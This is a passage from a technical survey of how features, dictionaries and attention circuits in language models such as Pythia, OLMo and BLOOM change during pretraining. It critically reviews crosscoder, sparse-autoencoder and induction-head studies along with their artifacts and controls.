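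Some features that appear exclusive to one model are also present in another. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways the standard L1 penalty can hide a feature's presence in one of the models.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak contribution. Suppose a feature has activation 1 whenever it is active, and contributes a vector of length s at some checkpoint. The best decoder norm n minimises (s − n)² + λn, which gives n = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.4, a late checkpoint with s = 1 gets a norm of 0.8, and an early checkpoint with s = 0.2 gets 0. The relative norm then makes the feature look exclusive to the late checkpoint, although the early checkpoint already had it at a fifth of its final strength.

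In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in different models. In the "keys" example, two exclusive features with activation 2, one for each checkpoint, would have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The single shared feature has the same penalty, so the penalty does not favor it. Lindsey and colleagues considered combining the norms as √(Σ‖dᵢ(c)‖²), which would lower the shared feature's penalty to 2.8. They used the plain sum, which is better suited to finding features specific to one model.

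To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and ask how much of it would help to rebuild the base model's activations. The answer is the number β that minimises

Σ_x ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(base, x)‖²

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, treating the late checkpoint as the chat model, the ratio would be 0.2. They detect shrinkage by repeating the calculation on the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling by repeating it on the part that other features rebuilt.

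On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed these tests. The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch and does not directly penalize decoder norms. With BatchTopK, most of the features that the crosscoder marked as exclusive passed the tests.

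Minder and colleagues also tested how the features affect behaviour. They added sets of BatchTopK features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the half with the highest relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of its answers, compared with 6 per cent for the half with the lowest. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by relative norm did not identify the important ones.

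These tests compared a base model with its chat version. But the form of the penalty causes both artifacts, so they should also arise between pretraining checkpoints, where a growing feature will often be weak at the earlier checkpoint. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different tokens.

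### When features form in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed record of features during pretraining in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from later.

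Instead of the L1 penalty, they penalized the hyperbolic tangent of each feature's contribution, tanh(fᵢ‖dᵢ(c)‖), and added a further penalty for features that are active very often. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Read Out* that because the tangent levels off at 1, a large contribution is penalized no more than a moderate one, and the penalty does not keep shrinking it. But the curve is almost a straight line for weak contributions, so a feature that is only slightly present at an early checkpoint may still lose its decoder vector there.

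Ge and colleagues checked their decoder norms against probes. For each feature in a small dictionary of 6,144, they fitted a new probe on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether the feature was active. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.87, so a low norm usually meant that the feature was hard to detect. They did not report this check for the larger dictionaries, which they used for most of their results.

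Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present in the untrained network, dropped and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then faded. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps. Some appeared abruptly and others grew slowly. Their onset is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are steps 512 and 2,000.

Once formed, most emergent features lasted. Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which each feature's norm was above 0.3, and for most features this was more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, which would be present at 21 checkpoints (66 per cent) if it never disappeared.

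The features' directions changed sharply around step 1,000. Decoder vectors from before that point were almost perpendicular to those from after it, while later vectors turned gradually and stayed clearly similar to the direction just after step 1,000. Part of the sharp turn may be an artifact, because an emergent feature has a very small decoder vector before it forms, and crosscoder training does little to determine the direction of such a small vector.

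How many features seem to fade also depends on which checkpoints the crosscoder covers. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations, using the readout matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. In a dictionary covering 32 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, 24 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02 per cent in a dictionary that started at step 256. A study that starts after the first few hundred steps would therefore miss almost all the early-decaying features in the readout.

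### Which features come later

More complex emergent features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between a feature's rating and the step at which it peaked was 0.31. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

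A clearer order appeared when they picked out three kinds of feature in Pythia 6.9B by fixed rules:

- Previous-token features respond to whatever token follows a particular word. They appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000.
- Induction features respond when a token appears for a second time in a repeated sequence, and help to predict the token that followed it before. Most appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
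- Context-sensitive features are active throughout passages of a specific kind. They appeared over the same long period as the induction features.

A dictionary can split one concept into several features that appear at different points in training, which can make it misleading to date the concept from any one of them. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia 160M that all respond to long passages with repeated text, each present during a separate stretch of training. Larger dictionaries contained more such features, but almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, whatever the dictionary's size. The model probably had the concept throughout, and the tokens on which the feature was active changed slightly, though the features viewed separately suggest that the model repeatedly lost and relearned it. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and found them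 mostly among features that are active very often.

### A statistical phase and a feature phase

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues explain this by dividing pretraining into two phases. The model first learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur (the statistical learning phase), then lowers the loss further by forming sparse features (the feature learning phase).

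Their evidence for the statistical phase is that the model's predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in a sample of 10 million tokens. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only those frequencies.

For the change between the phases, they measured how well the features fill the activation space. Each feature's dimensionality at a checkpoint is

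Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

where uᵢ is dᵢ rescaled to length 1. Three vectors of length 1 spread evenly around a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 each. They add up to 2, the dimension of the plane. If all three pointed the same way, each would have 1/3 and the total would be 1. In both Pythia models the total first fell and then rose around the turning point. In the largest dictionary for the 160M model, it ended at about 70 per cent of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features became compressed to make room for new ones.

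Probes show that the model learns more than token frequencies in the first of the two phases. In the study of Pythia 410M described earlier, the selectivity of a probe for subject–verb agreement rose fastest near step 297. He and colleagues found that by step 512, a probe on the final hidden state of Pythia 6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance. Some grammatical information is therefore linearly readable before most crosscoder features form. A crosscoder may miss this information if it is not yet sparse, or if it is too weak to be included in the dictionary.

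### Linking features to performance

To find out which features a task depends on, Ge and colleagues estimated what would happen to the model's output without each one. They used prompts such as "The teachers near the desk", together with a corrupted version in which the grammatical number was swapped. The score m was the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb. The attribution of feature i at a checkpoint is

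[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] · ∂m/∂fᵢ

where x is the original prompt and x̃ the corrupted one. The first factor is the change in the feature's activation, and the second is the rate at which the score changes with it.

This is faster than removing thousands of features one at a time, but it assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as a feature's activation changes. Suppose a score rises one-for-one with a feature's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the feature has activation 3. Removing the feature would lower the score by 1, but the simple estimate of its effect is zero because the rate of change at 3 is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the rate over several points between 0 and 3. With ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 2.7, the rate is 1 at four of them and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Ge and colleagues used integrated gradients with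 ten points, then ablated the highest-ranked features.

For sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, features for plural nouns became important first. Features that respond to the intervening phrase, or to its last word, came later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few dozen top features disrupted performance on every task. Keeping only the top features was enough to recover performance on all but one task, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object.

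As with other ablations, these results show what the model depended on at the checkpoints tested, not that performance improved because a given feature formed.

### Relative Indirect Effect

*Crosscoding Through Time* compares a few selected checkpoints instead of 32. To choose them for Pythia 1B, it tracked accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. Accuracy rose from chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with a smaller turning point at 1 billion. The study therefore used the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs of them and on the last three together. It did the same with 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo and BLOOM.

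The decoder norm shows whether a feature is present but not whether it matters for agreement. The study measures that with the indirect effect (IE), based on the score

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The IE is the value of m after setting the feature to zero, minus its value before. For example, if a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, m is −1.1. If both probabilities are 0.4 without the feature, m rises to 0 and the IE is 1.1. A positive IE means that the feature was helping. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) at checkpoint c is then

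RelIEᵢ(c) = |IEᵢ(c)| / Σ_k |IEᵢ(k)|

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. A feature with IEs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has RelIEs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the effects already add up to 1. If the effects were half as large, the RelIEs would be the same. The formula also drops the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another counts as shared.

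The study estimates IEs with integrated gradients, and lists as a limitation that these do not guarantee a causal effect. To check the estimates, it ablated the ten most important features for each of four agreement tasks, one at a time, and compared the effects at two checkpoints. The ranking by RelIE had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by ablation for both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 respectively for relative decoder norm. The approximation therefore works well for the strongest features. The test provides little evidence about weak features, or about features that can substitute for each other, where only removing both has an effect.

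Artifacts of the sparsity penalty can affect both RelIE and this check. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses the L1 penalty, which can shrink a feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint to zero even if the model has the concept and uses it. The feature acts on that checkpoint only through this vector, so the estimated effect and the ablation effect are then both zero.

### From word endings to grammatical classes

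People annotated the most important features by reading the passages on which each feature was most active, without seeing the feature's RelIE. The table gives examples from the three-checkpoint crosscoder for Pythia 1B.

| Feature responds to | RelIE at 1B tokens | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
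| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At 1 billion tokens, the model relied on features for particular words and endings. By 4 billion, it relied more on features for whole classes of noun. Accuracy then stayed about level up to 286 billion tokens, but the set of important features kept changing. Many of the top 100 features were important at both later checkpoints, while others were important at only one.

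The trend towards grammar after 4 billion tokens is less consistent than these examples suggest. Of the nine features that the full annotation lists as specific to the last checkpoint, three respond to grammatical classes, three to names, and two to line breaks, while one has no description. Several of the clearest features for plural nouns were specific to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, so much of the move from words to grammatical classes happened while accuracy was still rising. In OLMo, important features for line breaks persisted to 3 trillion tokens alongside more abstract ones.

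The early dates also need care because both Ge and colleagues and *Crosscoding Through Time* measure a feature's importance through the model's output, which depends on the readout. He and colleagues found that the readout lags behind the hidden states early in training. At step 512, their probe could already read the subject's number from Pythia 6.9B's hidden states, but the model's verb predictions were still at chance. Decoding Pythia 1B's hidden states from step 256 with the readout from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.5. The checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is close to step 512, so a feature may seem unimportant there because the readout cannot yet use it.

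### Readability and dead features

*Crosscoding Through Time* reports that features from very early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret, so the early part of a feature history is the least certain. If annotators couldn't describe a feature, it is unclear whether the feature was useless to the model or they just didn't recognize it.

Dead features, which never activate on the test text, were a smaller problem. The study links them to large gaps in training between the checkpoints, and an early checkpoint was not the main cause. The crosscoder for OLMo at 2 and 4 billion tokens had none, while the one for 33 billion and 3 trillion had 425, or 2.6 per cent of its features. The three-checkpoint Pythia crosscoder had 19.

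The quality of the rebuilt activations is a greater concern at the late checkpoints. In the study, replacing Pythia's middle-layer activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's rebuilt versions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The early increases are small partly because those models already predict poorly and have less accuracy to lose. Still, the dictionary leaves out much of what the final checkpoint uses to predict text, so feature histories omit it too.

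### Do language-specific features merge?

BLOOM's training text covers many languages, so *Crosscoding Through Time* used the model to test whether features for single languages give way to shared ones. At 6 billion tokens, the important features included one for the main verb that was active only in English, while features for punctuation were active in several languages. The study then took the ten most important features for agreement in each of six languages and counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation and brackets.

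The study interprets the rise as language-specific features consolidating into grammatical features common to several languages, but its annotations only partly support this. At least seven features specific to the 341-billion-token checkpoint appear in both the English and the French lists. Two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the annotators could not describe the other five. Some clearly grammatical and multilingual features, such as one for relative pronouns like "that" and "que", were about equally important at all three checkpoints, so they did not arise late.

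A crosscoder is also poorly suited to showing a merger directly. Because a feature has only one activation per token for all checkpoints, it cannot be active on English alone at 6 billion tokens and on four languages at 341 billion. A merger would instead appear as one feature fading while another grows. The same pattern would result if latent decoupling had given one unchanged concept a separate feature at each checkpoint. The French list contains a possible example, with four features for commas and similar punctuation specific to 6 billion tokens and two other punctuation features specific to 341 billion. Latent scaling could help separate the two explanations, but the study does not report it.

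### The cost of more checkpoints

Each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest dictionary for Pythia 160M has 98,304 features, and each activation has 768 entries. For 32 checkpoints, the encoders and decoders contain about 4.8 billion weights, roughly 30 times as many as the model itself, and they cover only one layer. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates that fitting a crosscoder on one A100 graphics processor takes 6 hours for two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 hours for three. He and colleagues fit the crosscoder to readout weights, which avoids running text through the checkpoints but covers only the last step of the model's computation.

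Monitoring a model during pretraining faces a more basic limit, because the encoder sums contributions from every checkpoint in the dictionary. A crosscoder that spans steps 1,000 to 143,000 cannot compute its features until the run reaches step 143,000. Partway through, a team can cover only the checkpoints it already has, and with the standard design it must retrain the dictionary to add the next one.

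## Separate dictionaries and the life histories of features

Unlike a crosscoder, a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint can be trained while pretraining is still running, but the researcher then has to match entries across the dictionaries.

### Two dictionaries for one checkpoint already differ

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP in the finished Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 entries and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if it had the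 same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42 per cent of entries were shared. In a dictionary four times as large for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

If a researcher compares dictionaries from steps 10,000 and 20,000 and finds partners for 42 per cent of the entries, that by itself is no evidence that the model changed. The match rate between checkpoints is meaningful only when compared with the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds.

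In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual features. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature in one dictionary, the share of the other 95 that contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75, but most features had a match in either almost all of the other dictionaries or almost none. This matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were half the size of theirs. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

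A feature can be unstable without being noise, because two dictionaries can divide the same space differently. Suppose one contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other contains (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same three dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupy largely the same subspace. So a feature with no match at the next checkpoint may survive as part of a subspace that the new dictionary divides differently.

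### Linking one dictionary to the next

Matching features by their decoder vectors works only while their directions stay the same. If a direction turns by 90 degrees, as in the "keys" example, this method records one feature disappearing and another forming. Matching features by the tokens on which they are active still works when directions rotate, but it can't detect the rotation.

Another remedy is to initialize each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one, so that a feature keeps the same entry number. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) call their version SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. For Pythia 410M, they trained the first dictionary on 300 million tokens from the untrained network, and each later one on 5 or 15 million. They justify the method by arguing that one training step changes an activation by at most about ηLG, where η is the learning rate,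 G bounds the size of the gradient, and L bounds how fast activations change with the weights. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is 1,000 times as large.

A dictionary that starts from its predecessor may also keep old entries simply because it started with them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B random decoder vectors and kept each vector's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or higher. For one type of autoencoder, explained variance fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. For another, a score for how well a language model could describe the features fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Since these autoencoders scored almost as well with vectors held near random starting points, a dictionary could surely keep its vectors near inherited ones without losing much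 performance.

Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall progression. This answers the concern that early features use up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. It doesn't rule out inertia, because each dictionary was still initialized from the one for a neighbouring checkpoint. A better test for inertia would be to train dictionaries from scratch at a few checkpoints and check which tracked features reappear.

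Using the same seed for every dictionary can create a similar false continuity. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this contributed to the good matches between layers of Gemma 2 found by another group, which used the same seed for every autoencoder.

### How features form and drift

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to several related tokens. To date their formation, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint, then went back to the activations of those same tokens at earlier checkpoints. Their progress measure is

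M(t) = S(t) − R(t)

where S(t) is the average cosine between pairs of these activations at checkpoint t, and R(t) is the average for randomly chosen tokens. If the 25 activations have an average cosine of 0.6 and random ones 0.2, M is 0.4.

For token-level features, M was high from the start, because even an untrained network gives every occurrence of "century" the same embedding. For concept-level features, M started lower and in most cases rose gradually. This version of M uses the final dictionary only to choose the tokens, so inertia in the earlier dictionaries cannot produce the rise. But because the tokens are chosen at the end, M misses every feature that formed and then vanished.

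Some token-level features narrowed during training. One responded at first to the word "firm" in any sense, including a firm mattress and an oil firm. By the final checkpoint, the examples that activated it most strongly all referred to companies, mostly law firms.

The directions took longer to settle than the meanings. Most decoder vectors started far from their final direction, turned towards it quickly in the middle of training and levelled off late. Many were still moving after people reading the top examples saw no further change in meaning. Inertia can't explain this drift, because it would make directions look too stable. Some of the drift may reflect changes in a feature's weaker activations, which readers of top examples might miss, and some may come from extra training of the autoencoder, which can move its vectors even if the model doesn't change. Continuing to train a dictionary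 on one fixed checkpoint would show how much of the movement comes from the extra training.

Xu and colleagues report similar patterns in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and in two GPT-2 replications. In the smaller replication, M briefly dropped to near zero early in training because all activations, related or not, pointed in almost the same direction.

### When languages separate and merge

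Comparing whole populations of features avoids the need to match individual ones. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* for LLM-jp-3 1.8B, a model whose training text contained 950 billion tokens of English and 592 billion of Japanese. They trained independent autoencoders on the middle layer at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active on a token. They used Wikipedia text, half in each language. They classed a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90 per cent of its top texts (up to 50) were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

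Most features were mixed at first, responding to both English and Japanese. The share of single-language features then rose, and towards the end the mixed share rose again. The late mixed features had little in common with the early ones. At step 100, mixed features responded to apparently random fragments. At step 10,000, typical features responded to the English word "known" or to the Japanese word for equipment. By the final step, one mixed feature responded to passages in either language that define a term.

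The language labels alone cannot distinguish noisy features early in training from later features that capture correspondences between languages. That distinction comes from the first 100 features at each checkpoint, which Inaba and colleagues sorted by hand. Uninterpretable features became steadily rarer, token-level features increased until the middle of training, and features for shared or related meanings increased after that. The checkpoints are a factor of ten apart, so the timing of these changes is approximate.

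*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, the later version of the paper, reports that larger models have a stronger bilingual tendency. According to Inaba's slides, this tendency is strongest near the middle layers. Inaba and colleagues also inserted parts of the fully trained model's representations into a partly trained model, and concluded from the effect on performance that the bilingual parts matter a great deal.

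These results support the rise in shared features that *Crosscoding Through Time* found in BLOOM. Latent decoupling cannot have caused them, because each dictionary covers only one checkpoint. But the features are not matched across checkpoints, so the results don't show whether an English feature and a Japanese one merged or a new bilingual feature formed alongside them.

### About fifty persistent features

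Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim based on separate dictionaries. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, they say that Pythia 160M and 410M are organised around a "carrier scaffold" of about 50 features that is largely in place after the first 1 per cent of training.

They trained independent autoencoders on four layers at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They paired features between neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on 20,000 tokens, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They called a feature a carrier if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 carriers, 37 of which were present by step 1,000, and the larger model had 49, 29 of which were present by then.

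The definition partly explains this early start, because a feature that first appears after step 40,000 cannot be present at four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also note that every carrier dates from step 1,000 under the strictest rule, which is true by definition because that rule requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints.

A more serious problem is that features which survive a chain of independent dictionaries may just be the ones that autoencoders find reliably. Features that were broadly active at step 1,000 were far more likely to last. In the 160M model, 43 per cent of the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest. But when dictionaries were trained on the same GPT-2 model with different seeds, the features that reappeared were also more active than those that didn't. Stecher and colleagues repeated the study with other seeds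 and found that the number of carriers varied by at most 12 per cent, but these may not have been the same features each time. Linking six dictionaries trained on the final checkpoint with different seeds would show how much persistence the method produces when the model doesn't change.

The dictionaries also had little training data. Each had 49,152 entries in the 160M model and trained on 4,000 batches of 64 activations, about five activations per entry. The analysis covers only the 2,408 entries, out of 196,608 across the four layers, that were active on at least 0.5 per cent of tokens at the final checkpoint.

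### How much faster is the first 1 per cent?

Stecher and colleagues report that features emerge, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. They calculate the rate by dividing the number of events between two checkpoints by the number of steps between them. If mismatches between seeds produced the same number of apparent births in every interval, the rate would still fall ninefold from the first interval (1,000 steps) to the second (9,000 steps).

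Their counts allow a rough correction. The counts include each birth once for every token on which the new feature is active. In the 410M model, this total fell from 1.414 million in the first interval to 287,000 in the second, a factor of 4.9. Dividing each total by the number of steps in its interval gives a factor of 44. For the 160M model, the factors are 8.4 and 75. The early burst is real, as other methods also found, but much of the headline figure comes from the spacing of the checkpoints.

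Some changes came late in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of the 160M model fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss continued to improve. Training the final dictionary on ten times as much data gave 38 active features instead of 37. The largest raw activation also fell, from 108 to 15, so the drop in active features was not an artifact of the autoencoder.

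### Does the model depend on the persistent features?

To test whether the carriers are "load-bearing", Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from the four layers at once and measured the increase in next-token loss. They compared this with the increase from removing about the same number of non-persistent roots and of leaves. Non-persistent roots have a similar place to the carriers in the hierarchy of broad and narrow features but a shorter history, while leaves are narrow features with nothing below them.

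| Features removed | Loss increase, 160M (95% interval) | Loss increase, 410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the 160M model, carriers and leaves differ greatly, but the comparison that isolates persistence is between carriers and roots, and their intervals overlap. The increases are also measured from a poor baseline, a model that already runs on rebuilt activations. In its last layer, those activations did more damage than replacing the layer with its average.

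Splitting the 51 carriers by whether their descriptions are clear weakens the claim further. Nineteen had unclear or meaningless descriptions, many of them for broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which include the discourse and word-ending features that make the scaffold sound like an organising structure, raised it by 0.001. Stecher and colleagues argue that the scaffold result holds without the 19, but by their own numbers the measured load nearly disappears.

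The 410M result is stronger. Removing the carriers did almost four times as much harm as removing the roots, and the gap appeared in every repetition. But removing the leaves also did more harm than removing the roots, which is hard to reconcile with a hierarchy in which the model depends most on broad features. Stecher and colleagues matched the roots to the carriers by layer and tier but don't report matching them by how often or how strongly they were active. The experiment therefore shows that removing the carriers harms the model, but leaves open whether their long history has anything to do with it.

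Their classifier used activity at step 1,000 to predict which features would become carriers, with an AUROC of 0.80 in the 160M model. Only four of the 37 features it ranked highest became carriers. That is nine times better than chance, but too inaccurate to identify the scaffold early.

In line with Xu and colleagues' results, Stecher and colleagues found that giving the carriers in the finished model their decoder vectors from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the carriers did. The directions of these features were still changing after step 1,000, even though what the features responded to had mostly settled by then.

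### Plausible features in untrained networks

All of this assumes that a feature in an early dictionary reflects something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the finished models, on the untrained models at step 0, and on copies of the finished models with random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. Some copies kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the finished models fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

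For 100 features per dictionary, a language model wrote a description from example texts, then used that description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. In Pythia 6.9B, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and random networks and near chance for the noise control. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for why random networks can score well, which is that their input already has structure. Suppose token embeddings are sparse combinations of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which is just as sparse but along different directions. An autoencoder can recover that structure even though the network has learned nothing. They also give evidence from toy models that random networks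 may add sparsity.

What does separate the two is how many different tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it tended to stay low. High entropy alone proves little, since the noise control had it too. A learned, abstract feature should combine high entropy with a description that works.

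Heap and colleagues cite two results that point the other way. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap in description scores also exists in their small models but narrows as models grow, and that useful chess concepts need not be sparse in the way words are. They claim only that average description scores cannot establish that autoencoders find something learned in trained models.

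The objection therefore applies more to some results than to others. It explains Xu and colleagues' token-level features at step 0, which they already treat as present from the start, but not the later rise of concept-level features. It is a reason for caution about Stecher and colleagues' counts, because their dictionaries for the 160M model had more active features on the untrained network (3,327) than on the finished one. Inaba and colleagues' results count against the objection, since the examples they show from step 100 look random. Perhaps the activations they studied, from a deeper layer, were nearly parallel at that step, as in the small GPT-2 model, leaving an autoencoder little to separate.

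### Controls for an early checkpoint

As with probes, an early checkpoint needs a random network as its baseline, with a dictionary trained on it in the same way. Step 0 alone is too lenient a baseline, because weights grow during training, and Heap and colleagues found that random copies with the finished model's weight statistics resembled that model more closely than step 0 did. A stricter control for step 1,000 would randomise that checkpoint's weights while keeping their mean and variance. The researcher can then report how much higher the real dictionary's entropy is than the random one's at a given description score, and train a second dictionary on the same checkpoint from a different seed to see which features recur.

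Ablation is a poor substitute for these controls very early in training. As with the early crosscoder results, the model already predicts badly, so ablation can reduce its accuracy only slightly.

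## How attention heads and circuits change during training

An attention head keeps the same position in the model throughout training, so researchers don't have to match heads across checkpoints as they do dictionary features. Head 6 in layer 4, for example, is always the same block of weights. But training changes the values of those weights, so researchers can't tell from a head's position what it does at a given checkpoint.

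### Attention heads and induction heads

To move information between positions, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over all positions up to i. If the exponents for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

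An induction head continues a repeated sequence. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to the vector at "sat" the information that the token before it was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "cat" matches keys that carry this information. It therefore attends to "sat" and raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

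If "cat sat" appears earlier in a text and "cat" appears again, an induction head predicts "sat". This rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. A single ordinary layer is not enough to implement it because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information.

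### The induction transition

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text, by how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

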